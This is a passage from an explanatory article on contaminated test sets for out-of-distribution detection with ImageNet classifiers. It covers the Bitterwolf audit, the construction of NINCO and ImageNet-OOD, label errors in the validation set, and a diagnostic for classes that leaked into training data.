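This is higher than $p$ whenever $a$ is larger than $b$. The figures are invented, but any reasonable classifier should be confident more often about objects it was trained on.

ImageNet-O has the lowest contamination of the five audited sets that come from ImageNet-21K, but this doesn't show that the filter did no harm, because the final rate also depends on the manual selection. If the students in the invented example had discarded 45 of the 60 contaminated images and none of the clean ones, 15 of the remaining 105 would be contaminated, or 14%. A neutral filter with no manual selection would give the same rate if 14% of the pool was contaminated to begin with. To find out what the filter did, somebody would have to count the contaminated images before and after it, without the manual step. Comparing ImageNet-O with the other ImageNet-21K sets can't replace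 that count, because their makers chose classes by different rules.

ImageNet-O was designed for a classifier with only 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, the ResNet-50 used in the filter was a classifier for those 200 classes. The filter therefore favours images that contain objects from those classes, because the network could recognise them. An image of one of the other 800 classes passes only if the network misclassifies it as one of the 200. The 20.2% contamination rate covers all 1,000 classes, so the rate for the original 200-class test can't be higher and is probably lower.

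### Four hundred images from each set

For their audit, Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 random images from each test set and looked for objects from the 1,000 training classes. They left out the few unclear images. They also checked three test sets not described so far.

- 360OpenSetClasses consists of the 360 classes that were in the ImageNet competition's list in 2010 but not in its 2012 list, which is the one used for ImageNet-1K. It includes "organ pipe", which coincides with the training class "organ".
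- C-OOD comes from *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023). Its makers wanted a more objective test than ImageNet-O, which they criticise for being built to fool one particular network. They filtered ImageNet-21K by class, but the result includes "orange" and "orange tree", and "orange" is a training class.
- OpenImage-O comes from the team behind ViM. It has 17,632 images from a general photo collection, and human labellers judged each one to be out-of-distribution.

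The table gives the contamination rates. The last column is the margin of error from sampling.

| Test set | How its makers chose the images | Contamination rate | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 scene categories, by name | 59.5% | ±5 |
| Species | 1,316 species not in ImageNet-21K | 57.0% | ±5 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 1,000 classes farther away in WordNet | 53.4% | ±5 |
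| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 1,000 classes closer in WordNet | 41.6% | ±5 |
| C-OOD | ImageNet-21K, filtered by class | 38.2% | ±5 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 1,000 random ImageNet-21K classes | 32.1% | ±5 |
| 360OpenSetClasses | 360 classes from the 2010 competition | 26.9% | ±4 |
| Textures | all 47 patterns | 25.6% | ±4 |
| ImageNet-O | confident images, then selection by hand | 20.2% | ±4 |
| Textures, reduced | 43 patterns | 20.0% | ±4 |
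| OpenImage-O | each image judged by people | 4.9% | ±2 |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant classes, by name | 2.5% | ±2 |

The margins follow from the usual formula for a proportion. For a rate $p$ in a sample of $n$ images, a 95% interval extends about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

in each direction. With 400 images and a rate of 50%, this is 4.9 percentage points. Leaving out the unclear images makes the samples slightly smaller, but even for Places, with 373 images, the margin is only 5.0 points. The audit can't establish that Places is worse than Species, or that ImageNet-O is worse than the reduced version of Textures. It does establish that a large part of Places is contaminated and that only a small part of OpenImage-O is.

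OpenImage-O is also the only set in the table for which people judged every image without first narrowing the choice by class or by a network's confidence. That fits the explanation of how contamination arises, although one set is not much evidence. The table doesn't include SUN, and the audit gives no rate for it. There is reason to suspect that SUN is contaminated too, because Huang and Li selected its categories in much the same way as those of Places.

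A test set's contamination rate depends on the list of training classes. If each contaminated picture in Places showed an object from just one class, only about 3% of the set would be contaminated on average for a classifier trained on 50 random ImageNet classes, because 50 is a twentieth of the full 1,000. This could affect the results of an experiment by Huang and Li, who trained networks on different numbers of ImageNet classes. The average FPR95 of MSP rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with all 1,000, which they take as evidence that detection becomes harder as the number of classes grows. That is plausible, but the share of test images that a detector should accept also grew with the number of classes.

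### What another team might have counted

The margins in the table cover only sampling error, not differences in how teams might judge the same 400 images. A team might overlook a small object, forget that something as ordinary as a plate is a training class, or mistake a lookalike for a training-class object.

Rozumnyi and colleagues provide some evidence of how much careful people can disagree. They re-examined the 474 images that an earlier project, ReImageNet, had marked as showing no ImageNet-1K class when it relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Two experienced annotators checked these images independently, with the help of a language model's description, reverse image search and pictures of the most similar classes, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They found a training-class object in 197 of the images and confirmed 205 as out-of-distribution. The other 72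 remained ambiguous.

The second team judged that two in five of the images the first team had declared free of training classes did contain one. These were unusually hard cases, the small remainder that the first team could not match to any class, so disagreement over ordinary photographs should be much lower. But people who have to remember 1,000 classes easily miss one, which makes a contaminated image look clean. This suggests that the rates in the table are more likely to be too low than too high.

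Some of these rates could be too high, since one team judged every borderline object using the same reading of the class names. But the main finding does not depend on borderline cases. If a second team rejected a quarter of the objects that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in each set, the rate would fall from 59.5% to about 45% for Places and from 25.6% to about 19% for Textures, and both sets would still be badly contaminated. Individual decisions matter more for the sets with the lowest rates, since 2.5% of the plant sample is only about ten images.

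### Other checks before and after 2023

Researchers had noticed the problem earlier with smaller images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of tiny pictures with 10 and 100 classes, were the usual training data in this field for years. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), by a different Yang et al., relabelled their test sets so that pictures of training classes no longer counted as out-of-distribution. *ICONIC-444* still lists contamination among the weaknesses of tests built on CIFAR. The ViM team removed the four texture categories a year after the relabelling. This was a much smaller correction, and comparing names was enough to justify it.

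Since 2023, other researchers have added examples and supporting evidence, but nobody seems to have repeated the count on random samples from these sets. Yang and colleagues described the overlaps in ImageNet-O, Species and C-OOD without estimating rates. *COSTARR* (2025) examined Places images on which two detectors disagreed, found training classes in some of them, and describes this as partial confirmation of the earlier audit. ICONIC-444 repeats the distinction between categorical and incidental contamination. Balachandran also cites the audit, and treats contaminated test images as a separate problem from his own finding.

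Rozumnyi and colleagues come closest to a new audit, but they examined ImageNet's own validation images, so the field still relies on one team's count for the older OOD sets. COSTARR uses that count to exclude every set with more than 20% contamination from its main results. ImageNet-O exceeds this cutoff by only 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so its true rate could be below 20%.

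Other papers still describe the same sets as clean. *Mysteries of the Deep* uses the Places subset and says its filtering eliminates semantic overlap with the training classes. It also describes all 5,640 Textures images as disjoint from those classes, including images from the four categories that the ViM team had removed three years earlier. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) also tests on the 50 Places categories and recommends them for their strong contrast with the objects in ImageNet.

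## How clean test sets are built and checked

Two teams responded to the contamination by building new test sets for ImageNet-1K classifiers. Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", from various collections and inspected every image. Yang and colleagues wanted test images that look as much like ImageNet's own as possible, so they built ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-21K and did most of the cleaning by removing whole classes.

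### Building NINCO

Each NINCO class began as a base class, meaning all the images under one label in an existing collection or in a new batch from the web. The researchers first checked the class against the training classes, using WordNet's definitions, iNaturalist's taxonomy and Wikipedia, and rejected it if any keyword of a training class covered it. One class in NINCO is named "water dispenser (jugless)", presumably because "water jug" is a training class and many dispensers have a jug on top.

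The inspectors then went through the images one at a time. Few people can remember 1,000 class names, so the screen displayed a ViT's five most likely training classes beside each photograph. The inspectors removed a photograph if a training-class object was even partly visible, or if they could not tell whether one was. They also removed photographs that did not show the labelled object, since many iNaturalist pictures show only an animal's traces or remains. They generally trusted iNaturalist's experts to identify the species, but checked the labels from other sources themselves.

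The result is 5,879 images in 64 classes.

| Source | Classes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Species | 35 | Galápagos fur seal, marbled newt |
| New downloads from Flickr and other sites | 8 | fireworks, shuttlecock |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 7 | donuts, French fries |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 4 | stapler, scissors |
| MYNursingHome (indoor objects) | 4 | door, walker |
| Places | 3 | sky, forest path |
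| New downloads from iNaturalist | 2 | caracal, skipper caterpillar |
| ImageNet-21K | 1 | bagpipe |

More than half the classes have exactly 100 images. The smallest class, a clam, has 31, and the largest, a salamander called the two-toed amphiuma, has 176.

Species can serve as the main source despite its contamination rate of 57.0%, because many of its contaminated images belong to species that fall under a training class, such as the fungi that count as mushrooms. The first check rejects those species. The labels of the remaining species are reliable, so the second check only has to find stray objects.

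Paid online workers or students cleaned most earlier sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues did all the cleaning themselves, which they argue let them research doubtful cases and decide similar cases in the same way. The disadvantage is that a questionable reading of a class name affects every image it applies to. For example, their decision to treat the caracal, a wild cat also called the "desert lynx", as separate from the training class "lynx" could be disputed. The decision is defensible because zoologists now place the caracal in a separate genus, but ImageNet's keyword searches may have picked up some caracals among the lynxes.

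### Can a program do the filtering?

Bitterwolf and colleagues think that building a clean and challenging test set requires checking the images by hand, because a program that could filter difficult images correctly would already solve out-of-distribution detection.

Cleaning a test set with an out-of-distribution detector would make that detector look better than it is. Suppose the ViT with the Mahalanobis score had cleaned NINCO by discarding every image it accepted as in-distribution. It accepts 89 of NINCO's 91 photographs of Galápagos fur seals, so only two would be left. The set would lose some of its hardest images, and the detector would then have an FPR95 of 0%, because every image it wrongly accepts would be gone. Photographs with training-class objects that it wrongly rejected would stay in the set, and the test would count those rejections as correct.

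The argument applies only to challenging images. A program can easily produce clean images that any detector should handle, and Bitterwolf and colleagues supply 17 "unit tests" of 400 such images each, including plain black or white images, stripes, random noise and single colours. They suggest counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of its images, and reporting the number of failures separately from the results on photographs. Accepting 20% of single-colour images would be a serious fault, but it would barely show in an average over many classes. Separate tests also reveal narrower faults, since some detectors reject most single-colour images but accept every black one.

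The argument's weak point is its assumption that a filter has no more information than a detector. A detector gets one image and a classifier for the 1,000 training classes. A filter could also use the source label, a network trained on far more classes, or several networks together. For example, a filter based on the ViT that learned a fur seal class from ImageNet-21K could have kept most of the fur seal photographs. A filter can therefore be better than the detectors under test, so "impossible" is too strong. However, it would still miss some objects, and those errors would stay in the set until a stronger detector found the objects and was scored as wrong.

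Programs may be more useful for checking class names. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) addresses a similar problem in a detector that compares each image with a long list of words for things outside the training classes. The list included words such as "african daisy", although "daisy" is a training class. WordNet's hierarchy didn't help, because it places "african daisy" and "daisy" at the same level and splits the kinds of mushroom between two branches. For each word, *NegRefine* therefore takes the ten most similar training classes and asks a language model whether the word is a subcategory of any of them.

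They used this check on the detector's word list, not on test images. Asking the same question about a test set's class names would probably catch "king vulture" but miss "police dog", which is not a kind of German shepherd. The check also can't detect incidental contamination, because the language model isn't given the image.

### Why NINCO reports each class separately

The usual summary of a detector's performance on NINCO is the average of its FPR95 over the 64 classes:

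$$\text{mean FPR} = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{k=1}^{64} \text{FPR}_k$$

The average gives every class the same weight, although the salamander class has almost six times as many images as the clam class. Bitterwolf and colleagues advise against reporting only this average. Nobody knows which new objects a deployed system will encounter, or how often, so there is no correct way to weight the classes.

An average also hides large differences between classes. The ViT with the Mahalanobis score has a mean FPR of 27.5%, yet it accepts 98% of the fur seals and none of the California pitcher plants. For a system that monitors coastal wildlife, the figure for fur seals matters much more than the average.

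Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the result for every class, along with a curve that shows the share of classes with an FPR of $x$ or lower, for each $x$. The area above this curve equals the mean FPR. For example, with two classes at 20% and 60%, the curve is zero below 20%, one half from 20% to 60%, and one from 60% onward. The area above it is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, the average of the two rates. The curve also shows whether a lower mean comes from the easy classes or the hard ones.

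Results for each class also help to judge a new method. An improvement on most classes is stronger evidence than a lower mean FPR, because a method can lower the mean by doing well on a narrow range of test images. But each class is small, so a difference of a few percentage points on one class could easily be due to chance. At an FPR near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points for a class with 100 images and about 18 points for the 31 clam images.

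### Cleaned samples from the older sets

The audit of the older test sets also produced a second collection of clean images. Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 images from each set and removed the contaminated and unclear ones, which left 2,715 in total. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein count eleven source sets in the notes that accompany the *NINCO* download. Ansari and colleagues, who call the collection "Clean", count twelve, probably because the audit's table lists Textures twice and so has twelve rates.

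The cleaned samples of older test sets, unlike NINCO, let a researcher measure the effect of cleaning alone. The researcher can test one detector on the original 400 images from Places and again on the clean ones among them. The source and categories stay the same, so the change in FPR95 comes from removing the contaminated and unclear images. Comparing a result on Places with one on NINCO would mix this effect with the effect of switching to different classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend that anyone who has to report results on an older set for comparison with earlier papers also test on the cleaned version, to see whether contamination has affected the conclusions.

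The samples were also drawn at random from their source sets, so the FPR on the clean Places images estimates the FPR on the clean part of the whole Places test set. The estimate is rough because only about 151 of the 400 Places images remained after cleaning, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points at an FPR near 50%.

Another problem with treating all 2,715 images as one test set is that the cleanest sources contribute the most images. The iNaturalist plants supply about two and a half times as many as Places. Ansari and colleagues use the collection this way, then average the result with results on iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and NINCO. The cleaned collection also includes images from iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, so those two sources affect the average twice.

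The collection has no images from SUN, which Bitterwolf and colleagues did not audit. Ansari and colleagues extended the audit to SUN and found that 26.2% of the images belonged to training classes, about the same rate as in Textures. This supports the suspicion that SUN shares the problems of Places, although its rate is less than half as high. Ansari and colleagues left SUN, Textures and Places out of their main evaluation.

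### Building ImageNet-OOD

Yang and colleagues started from the same processed version of ImageNet-21K that was used to build the Semantic Shift Benchmark. They removed the 1,000 training classes and every class above or below one of them in WordNet. This rule would have kept "rainbow lorikeet" out of the Semantic Shift Benchmark.

Next they removed everything that WordNet places below "organism". Some classes in that branch overlap in ways the hierarchy does not record, such as "herbivore" and "cattle", and they removed the whole branch rather than search for these cases one by one. The finished set still has a few classes of people, such as "astronaut" and "nurse", but no classes like NINCO's fur seals and newts.

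The remaining 5,074 classes could still be hard to tell apart from training classes by eye, as a viola is from a violin. Checking each of them against all 1,000 training classes would have taken 5,074,000 comparisons, so Yang and colleagues considered only sister classes, those that share a direct parent with a training class. For example, the training class "microwave" has sisters such as "food processor" and "oven" under "kitchen appliance". This left 2,874 candidates and 13,831 pairs to compare. The researchers looked at example images for these pairs and chose 1,000 classes that they considered unambiguous.

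Yang and colleagues then allowed for the possibility that a classifier has learned a broader category than its label names, as the dog-and-vehicle classifier may in effect recognise animals. If "microwave" were the only training class under "kitchen appliance", a network could label every kitchen appliance a microwave without making a mistake in training. An oven would then be an unusual example of a familiar class for that network. To avoid this, they replaced each training class with the broadest WordNet category that still separated it from the others, and removed candidate classes that fell within those categories. This did not remove every class that shares a parent category with a training class, and "food processor" is still in the test set.

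Finally, they examined the 1,000 images whose ResNet-50 features were closest to those of ImageNet-1K validation images, and removed individual images as well as whole classes. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

Yang and colleagues report that selecting the classes took about 20 hours and the final review took six. If the 20 hours went to comparing the 13,831 pairs, each comparison took about five seconds. Six hours would allow about 22 seconds for each of the 1,000 closest images but less than one second for each image in the finished set, so the final review can't have been a careful inspection of every image.

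The size of the set also suggests that very few individual images were removed. The researchers selected 50 images at random, apparently for each class, which would give 31,850 images for 637 classes, and the final set has 31,807. So people checked the classes of ImageNet-OOD fairly closely, but they didn't check most of its images individually, as was done for NINCO.

### What the class checks could miss

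Yang and colleagues justify comparing only sister classes by reasoning that ImageNet's makers had already avoided ambiguity when they chose the 1,000 classes, so classes in different branches of WordNet should rarely be confused. Their own example of the aqualung contradicts this. "Aqualung" is not a sister class of "scuba diver", yet nearly all its photographs show a scuba diver. They removed the class only in the final stage, when they looked at the images closest to ImageNet-1K.

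Similar cases seem to remain. The published class list includes "chin rest", the part of a violin held under the jaw, and "ski binding", which attaches a boot to a ski. "Violin" and "ski" are both training classes. Removing the classes above and below "violin" in WordNet's hierarchy leaves "chin rest" in, because the hierarchy records what a thing is a kind of, not what it is a part of. Most photographs of a chin rest probably show at least part of a violin or a viola.

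Two such classes make up only 0.3% of the set. Food could be a bigger problem, because more than 100 of the 637 classes are foods, including "omelet", "paella" and "fried egg". Cooked food often comes on a plate, and the audit of the older sets counted plates as training-class objects. If half the pictures in 100 of these classes showed a plate, they alone would give ImageNet-OOD a contamination rate of about 8%. The one-half figure is made up, and the true rate could be much lower. Measuring it would require inspecting a random sample, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did for the older sets.

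Yang and colleagues acknowledge some imperfections. For example, a "map" can be an object in a photograph, but the whole image can also be a diagram, which looks quite different from a typical ImageNet picture.

### Clean labels and matching photographs

The two sets differ in almost every design choice.

| | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 5,879 | 31,807 |
| Classes | 64 | 637 |
| Source | Species and seven other sources | ImageNet-21K |
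| Choice of classes | by hand, for difficulty and variety | WordNet rules, then by hand |
| Living things | 37 classes | mostly excluded |
| Checked by people | every image | every class, but only about 1,000 images closely |
| Covariate shift | not controlled | limited by using the same collection process |

Yang and colleagues criticise NINCO and OpenImage-O for having too few images or classes, or for collecting images differently from ImageNet. Either could introduce covariate shift that detectors exploit. For example, a photograph from a nursing home dataset may differ from an ImageNet photograph in lighting, framing and camera, whatever object it shows.

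The researchers illustrate the risk with an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich. A ResNet-50 classified it correctly with a probability of almost 100%, and the energy and ViM scores both ranked it above 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. When they zoomed in on the ostrich, the network still gave the correct class a probability of 98%, but the photograph ranked above only 83.7% of the ImageNet-OOD images by energy and 61.6% by ViM. If the images in an OOD test set differed from ImageNet's in framing, ViM would get credit for reacting to that difference.

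There is also some evidence that ImageNet-OOD avoids simple differences of this kind. Yang and colleagues computed detector scores with five untrained networks, which had random weights. These networks have learned nothing about any class, so their scores should separate two sets of images no better than chance. The detectors still scored heavily blurred ImageNet photographs as out-of-distribution, but on ImageNet-OOD their AUROC was about 0.5, which is chance level. So ImageNet-OOD does not differ from ImageNet-1K in the simple visual patterns that affect an untrained network. Yang and colleagues did not run this check on NINCO, so their criticism of that set is plausible but not confirmed by measurement.

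The check can't rule out differences that only a trained network would detect, and removing living things introduces one. About 40% of the 1,000 training classes are animals, while ImageNet-OOD has almost none. Suppose a detector gives every animal photograph a high score and everything else the same low score. Across pairs of one in-distribution image and one OOD image, it would rank the in-distribution image higher in 40% and tie in the other 60%, with each tie counting half. Its AUROC would be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, although it couldn't recognise any new class. Real detectors do not work like this, but any score that tends to be higher for animals will have a somewhat inflated AUROC. NINCO has less of this problem because its OOD classes include many animals.

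Using the same source also restricts which networks the set can test. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21K will usually have been trained on the images in ImageNet-OOD, with their correct labels. NINCO takes only its bagpipe images from ImageNet-21K, but many of its other classes also exist there under the same or a similar name. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether pretrained networks had a larger advantage on those classes than on the others and found no substantial difference.

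A test maker who wants both clean labels and matching photographs would have to inspect ImageNet-21K images one by one, as was done for NINCO. This would be slow, and the inspectors could not rely on the labels as NINCO's inspectors relied on iNaturalist's experts. Until then, a method that improves on both ImageNet-OOD and NINCO is more convincing than one that improves on only one of them, because extra covariate shift can't easily explain a gain on ImageNet-OOD and leftover training-class objects can't easily explain a gain on NINCO.

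### Doubts about the inspection

Even an image-by-image inspection can go wrong. In NINCO's case, the ViT's five guesses may have influenced the inspectors who were shown them. Inspectors will look for oranges if "orange" is in the list, but they may overlook a small pole in the background if no listed class suggests one. The training-class objects left in NINCO would then be mainly those that the ViT missed. A detector based on the same network would probably reject many of those images and be scored as correct, while a later network that found the objects would be penalized.

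The alternative, relying on memory, has its own problems. Rozumnyi and colleagues found training-class objects in two out of five of the difficult images an earlier team had declared free of them. The guesses should reduce this kind of error for every object the ViT recognises. As a simple control, a second group could inspect a random sample with guesses from a different network and count the objects the first group missed.

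A few missed objects would not change the overall result much. If a share $r$ of the images is still contaminated, and a detector accepts a share $A$ of those and a share $F$ of the clean ones, the test reports

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{test}} = (1-r)F + rA$$

The measured FPR differs from the true rate $F$ by $r(A-F)$, which is at most $r$. If the inspectors missed 59 images (1% of NINCO), the FPR over all the images would be wrong by at most one percentage point. In Places, where the contamination rate is 59.5%, the error can be far larger. Results for single classes are also more sensitive. Two missed objects among the 31 clam images could shift the FPR for that class by about six points.

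Another concern is that an average over hand-picked classes does not estimate anything beyond those classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues reply that nobody can draw a random sample from all the concepts a system might encounter. That is true of any test set, including ImageNet-OOD, whose makers also chose classes by hand, but it is also a reason not to read too much into the average. For the ViT with the Mahalanobis score, the error rates of NINCO's classes have a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. If the 64 classes were a random draw from a larger pool, the standard error of the mean would be about 3.7 points, so another draw could easily give 22% or 33% instead of 27.5%. Comparisons between two detectors are more reliable because both are tested on the same classes.

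Dropping doubtful images may also make the test easier. An image is often doubtful because an object is half hidden or closely resembles a training class, and detectors may find such images hard too. But nobody knows the correct answer for these images, so keeping them would penalise some detectors for being right. The effect of dropping them is probably modest. In the audit of the older sets, at most 6.7% of a sample was unclear. If the inspectors had dropped that share from NINCO, and the detector would have accepted every one of those images, putting them back would raise its FPR from 27.5% to about 32%.

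Strictly removing images that contain training-class objects leaves plainer pictures. Most of the 1,000 training classes are ordinary things, and a cluttered photograph is more likely to include one of them than a close-up of a single object is. The in-distribution images are not filtered this way, so the cleaning can itself introduce a covariate shift. This may matter for scores such as MSP, which tend to be lower when an image contains several objects. ImageNet-OOD should have less of this shift than NINCO, because few individual images were removed from that dataset.

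## Three other faults that are easily confused with contamination

Cleaning the OOD images fixes only one part of a test. The test also uses in-distribution images to set the threshold, training data to fit the detector, and a network that should not have been trained on the new classes. A fault in any of these can produce results that are easy to mistake for an effect of contamination, or for a real strength or weakness of the detector.

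| Fault | What is wrong | Usual effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | OOD images show training classes | too bad |
| Novel objects on the in-distribution side | Some in-distribution test images show no training class | slightly too bad |
| Fit-set leak | A class treated as new is still in the data used to fit the detector | far too bad, sometimes below chance |
| Earlier exposure | The network saw the "new" classes in pretraining | possibly too good |

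### Novel objects on the in-distribution side

The test sets the FPR95 threshold using the ImageNet validation images and treats every one as showing a training class. Some are mislabelled and show no training class. One photograph labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish that belongs to none of the 1,000 classes. A detector is right to reject this photograph, but the test counts the rejection as an error.

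Researchers have relabelled the validation set several times. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* lists one project that covered 40% of the images and another that covered 20%. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, set out to correct the labels for the whole set, and found that recent classifiers had improved much less on the new labels than on the old ones. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest effort, ReImageNet. Seven trained annotators, none of them subject experts, worked through the classes in related groups, with suggestions from image recognition models beside each picture. They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images showed more than one training class, and 3.8% showed none.

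In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues used these errors to build an OOD test set, Fi-ImageNet-1k. They started from the 2,597 validation images that ReImageNet had not assigned to any class. These make up 5.2% of the set rather than 3.8%, but the two figures may come from different versions of ReImageNet, which is still under revision. The annotators had marked 474 of the images "no ImageNet-1k class" and the other 2,123 "uncertain".

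New annotators then examined every image using the procedure described for the 474. They also saw a list of classes often confused with the original label in ReImageNet. They accepted an image as out-of-distribution only if they could name what it showed and saw no training-class object in it. If they could not all agree on an image, it counted as ambiguous.

| ReImageNet's mark | Images | Out-of-distribution | Training class present | Ambiguous |
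|---|---|---|---|---|
| "no ImageNet-1k class" | 474 | 205 (43.2%) | 197 (41.6%) | 72 (15.2%) |
| "uncertain" | 2,123 | 450 (21.2%) | 765 (36.0%) | 908 (42.8%) |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 (25.2%) | 962 (37.0%) | 980 (37.7%) |

The 655 out-of-distribution images became Fi-ImageNet-1k, which covers 522 concepts. Rozumnyi and colleagues returned the 962 images with a training class to the in-distribution set and dropped the 980 ambiguous images, which left 48,365 in-distribution images.

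The 655 images make up 1.3% of the validation set. The true share of novel images is probably higher, because some of the ambiguous images may be novel too. The team also had no reason to look at images that ReImageNet had wrongly matched to a class.

### Why "no class" is a hard verdict

ReImageNet's annotators were trained and had help from models, yet 41.6% of the images they marked "no ImageNet-1k class" turned out to contain one. One reason is that an annotator has to rule out 1,000 classes to declare that an image shows none of them, but only has to find one object to confirm that it shows a training class. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) calls it infeasible to have untrained annotators choose from all 1,000, so its annotators chose from a short list of candidates for each image. The object may belong to a class that isn't on that list, as can also happen with the five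 guesses shown to NINCO's inspectors.

The other reason is that novel images are rare in the validation set. Of the roughly 48,400 images with a training class, the annotators marked only 197 as "no ImageNet-1k class", a miss rate of 0.4%, or 2% if the 765 "uncertain" images also count as misses. But the group marked "no ImageNet-1k class" included only 205 confirmed novel images, so the 197 misses were enough to make up two fifths of it.

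Some of the 197 may reflect different labeling rules rather than mistakes. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, but found that the labels then depended on how hard each annotator looked for things only a few dozen pixels wide. They changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first glance. Rozumnyi and colleagues searched the whole image, so an image with a small pole in the background could have no class under Volkov's rule and a training class under theirs.

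The reliability of a "clean" verdict on an OOD test image therefore depends on how much of the original pool was contaminated. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 images from a source like Species, where 57% are contaminated, and overlook 2% of the contaminated ones. About 11 of those would remain among 441 accepted images, a contamination rate of 2.6%. If they overlook 10%, the rate is 11.7%. The higher miss rate is plausible because the training-class object in an OOD image is often incidental, whereas ImageNet's collectors searched for each object by name. Rejecting whole contaminated classes before the inspection, as NINCO's makers did, leaves fewer such objects to miss.

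Comparing the annotators' answers with a model's also helps. Volkov and colleagues cite a study of difficult images on which the language model GPT-4o and the annotators gave different answers. The annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own in about half the cases. They had been right in the rest, so the model could not have replaced them.

### What novel images do to the threshold

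Suppose the picture labelled "hay" in the ten-image test from the first section really shows a pile of pine needles, which is not a training class. This error makes the detector look worse than it is, because the picture has the lowest in-distribution score, 0.47, and therefore sets the threshold. Without it, the threshold rises to 0.66, the detector rejects the doughnut, and FPR95 falls from 40% to 20%.

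For the full validation set, let $\nu$ be the share of in-distribution images that are actually novel. At the chosen threshold the detector rejects a share $R$ of the novel images and a share $G$ of the genuine ones. The threshold has to reject 5% of the whole set, so

$$\nu R + (1-\nu)G = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad G = \frac{0.05 - \nu R}{1-\nu}$$

If the detector rejects more than 5% of the novel images, $G$ is below 5%. The threshold is then too low, so the detector accepts more OOD images than it would at the correct threshold.

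With $\nu$ = 1.3%, a perfect detector would reject all 655 novel images. The threshold allows 2,500 rejections in total, so the detector could reject only 3.7% of the genuine images instead of 5%. Existing detectors reject far fewer of the novel images. The best combination of a supervised network and a standard score in Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests rejected about 36% of them, which gives $G$ = 4.6%. If all 980 ambiguous images were also novel, and a detector rejected every novel image, $G$ would fall to 1.8%.

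The effect is small today but grows as detectors improve. The effect on AUROC is also small. If a detector has a true AUROC of 0.95 and scores the mislabelled novel images the same way as the OOD images, replacing 1.3% of the in-distribution images with such images lowers the AUROC by about 0.006.

Cleaning the OOD images doesn't fix this fault. Even if NINCO contains no training-class objects, mislabelled validation images can still lower the threshold used with it. But the fault can't explain why a detector does worse on Places than on NINCO, since both tests normally use the same validation images and therefore the same threshold.

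Removing the ambiguous images may shift the threshold too far the other way. Some are too degraded to judge, and detectors probably give many of those low scores whatever they show. Removing these low-scoring images raises the threshold, even if some of them did contain a training class.

Fi-ImageNet-1k may also be unfair as a test. In 358 of its 655 images, the object is a close relative of the class on the original label, such as a different breed or a species in the same genus. ImageNet's training images went through the same labelling process as the validation images. If 1.3% of them also show objects outside the 1,000 classes, that is about 17,000 images, though the share could well differ because earlier work found other differences between the two sets. A network may therefore have learned from photographs of the same relative under the training class's label. Bitterwolf and colleagues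 excluded Sumatran orangutans from their test set for a similar reason. Accepting such an image is still an error by the meaning of the class names, but the training labels may be part of the cause.

### A trained class treated as new

Researchers sometimes make a difficult test by treating one class of a dataset as new. This works if they train the network without that class. If they only relabel the class "out-of-distribution" and leave its examples in the training data, the detector has to reject a class it was trained on.

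Balachandran reports such a case in a single-author preprint from July 2026. He tested a detector on a benchmark of scanned documents with classes such as memos, forms and résumés. The detector switches off random parts of a network, summarises how the features change in 77 numbers, and computes a Mahalanobis score from them. With memos as the new class, its AUROC was 0.326, well below chance. The network had learned to classify memos in training, and the data used to compute the detector's mean and covariance also included memos.

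He then deleted the memos from the training data and trained the network again. The table gives averages over five training runs. The last column shows results for a linear classifier that, unlike a real detector, learns from labelled examples of both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data.

| Memos | This detector | Mahalanobis on ordinary features | Nearest neighbours | Classifier with labels |
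|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the training and fitting data | 0.326 | 0.555 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| removed, network retrained | 0.911 | 0.937 | 0.924 | 0.985 |

A second check, which didn't need retraining, showed that the detector was not broken. Balachandran kept the original network but replaced the memos with advertisements, which it had not been trained on, and the AUROC was 0.936.

Under the strict definition, the faulty test is completely contaminated, because every memo belongs to a training class. The remedy differs from the one for Places, where the researcher removes a hayfield picture from the test. Here the memos can stay in the test, but the researcher has to remove them from the training data.

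A trained class does not always produce an AUROC below 0.5. If memos looked exactly as familiar as the other documents, the AUROC would be 0.5. It falls below that when the class lies closer to the centre of the fitting data than the average in-distribution image does. Balachandran later leaked classes into the fitting data on purpose in 20 settings, and the better of two standard detectors had an AUROC between 0.25 and 0.78, with an average of 0.51. On average, then, a leak reduces the detector to about chance, and whether the AUROC is above or below 0.5 depends on the position of the class.

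### A diagnostic for leaked classes

Balachandran proposes a check that needs no retraining. It takes the features the network has already computed and compares two numbers. One is the AUROC of a linear classifier trained with labels to separate the supposed new class from the rest, and the other is the better AUROC of two ordinary detectors, Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours. The check flags a leak if

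$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{labels}} \geq 0.95 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{AUROC}_{\text{detector}} < 0.65$$

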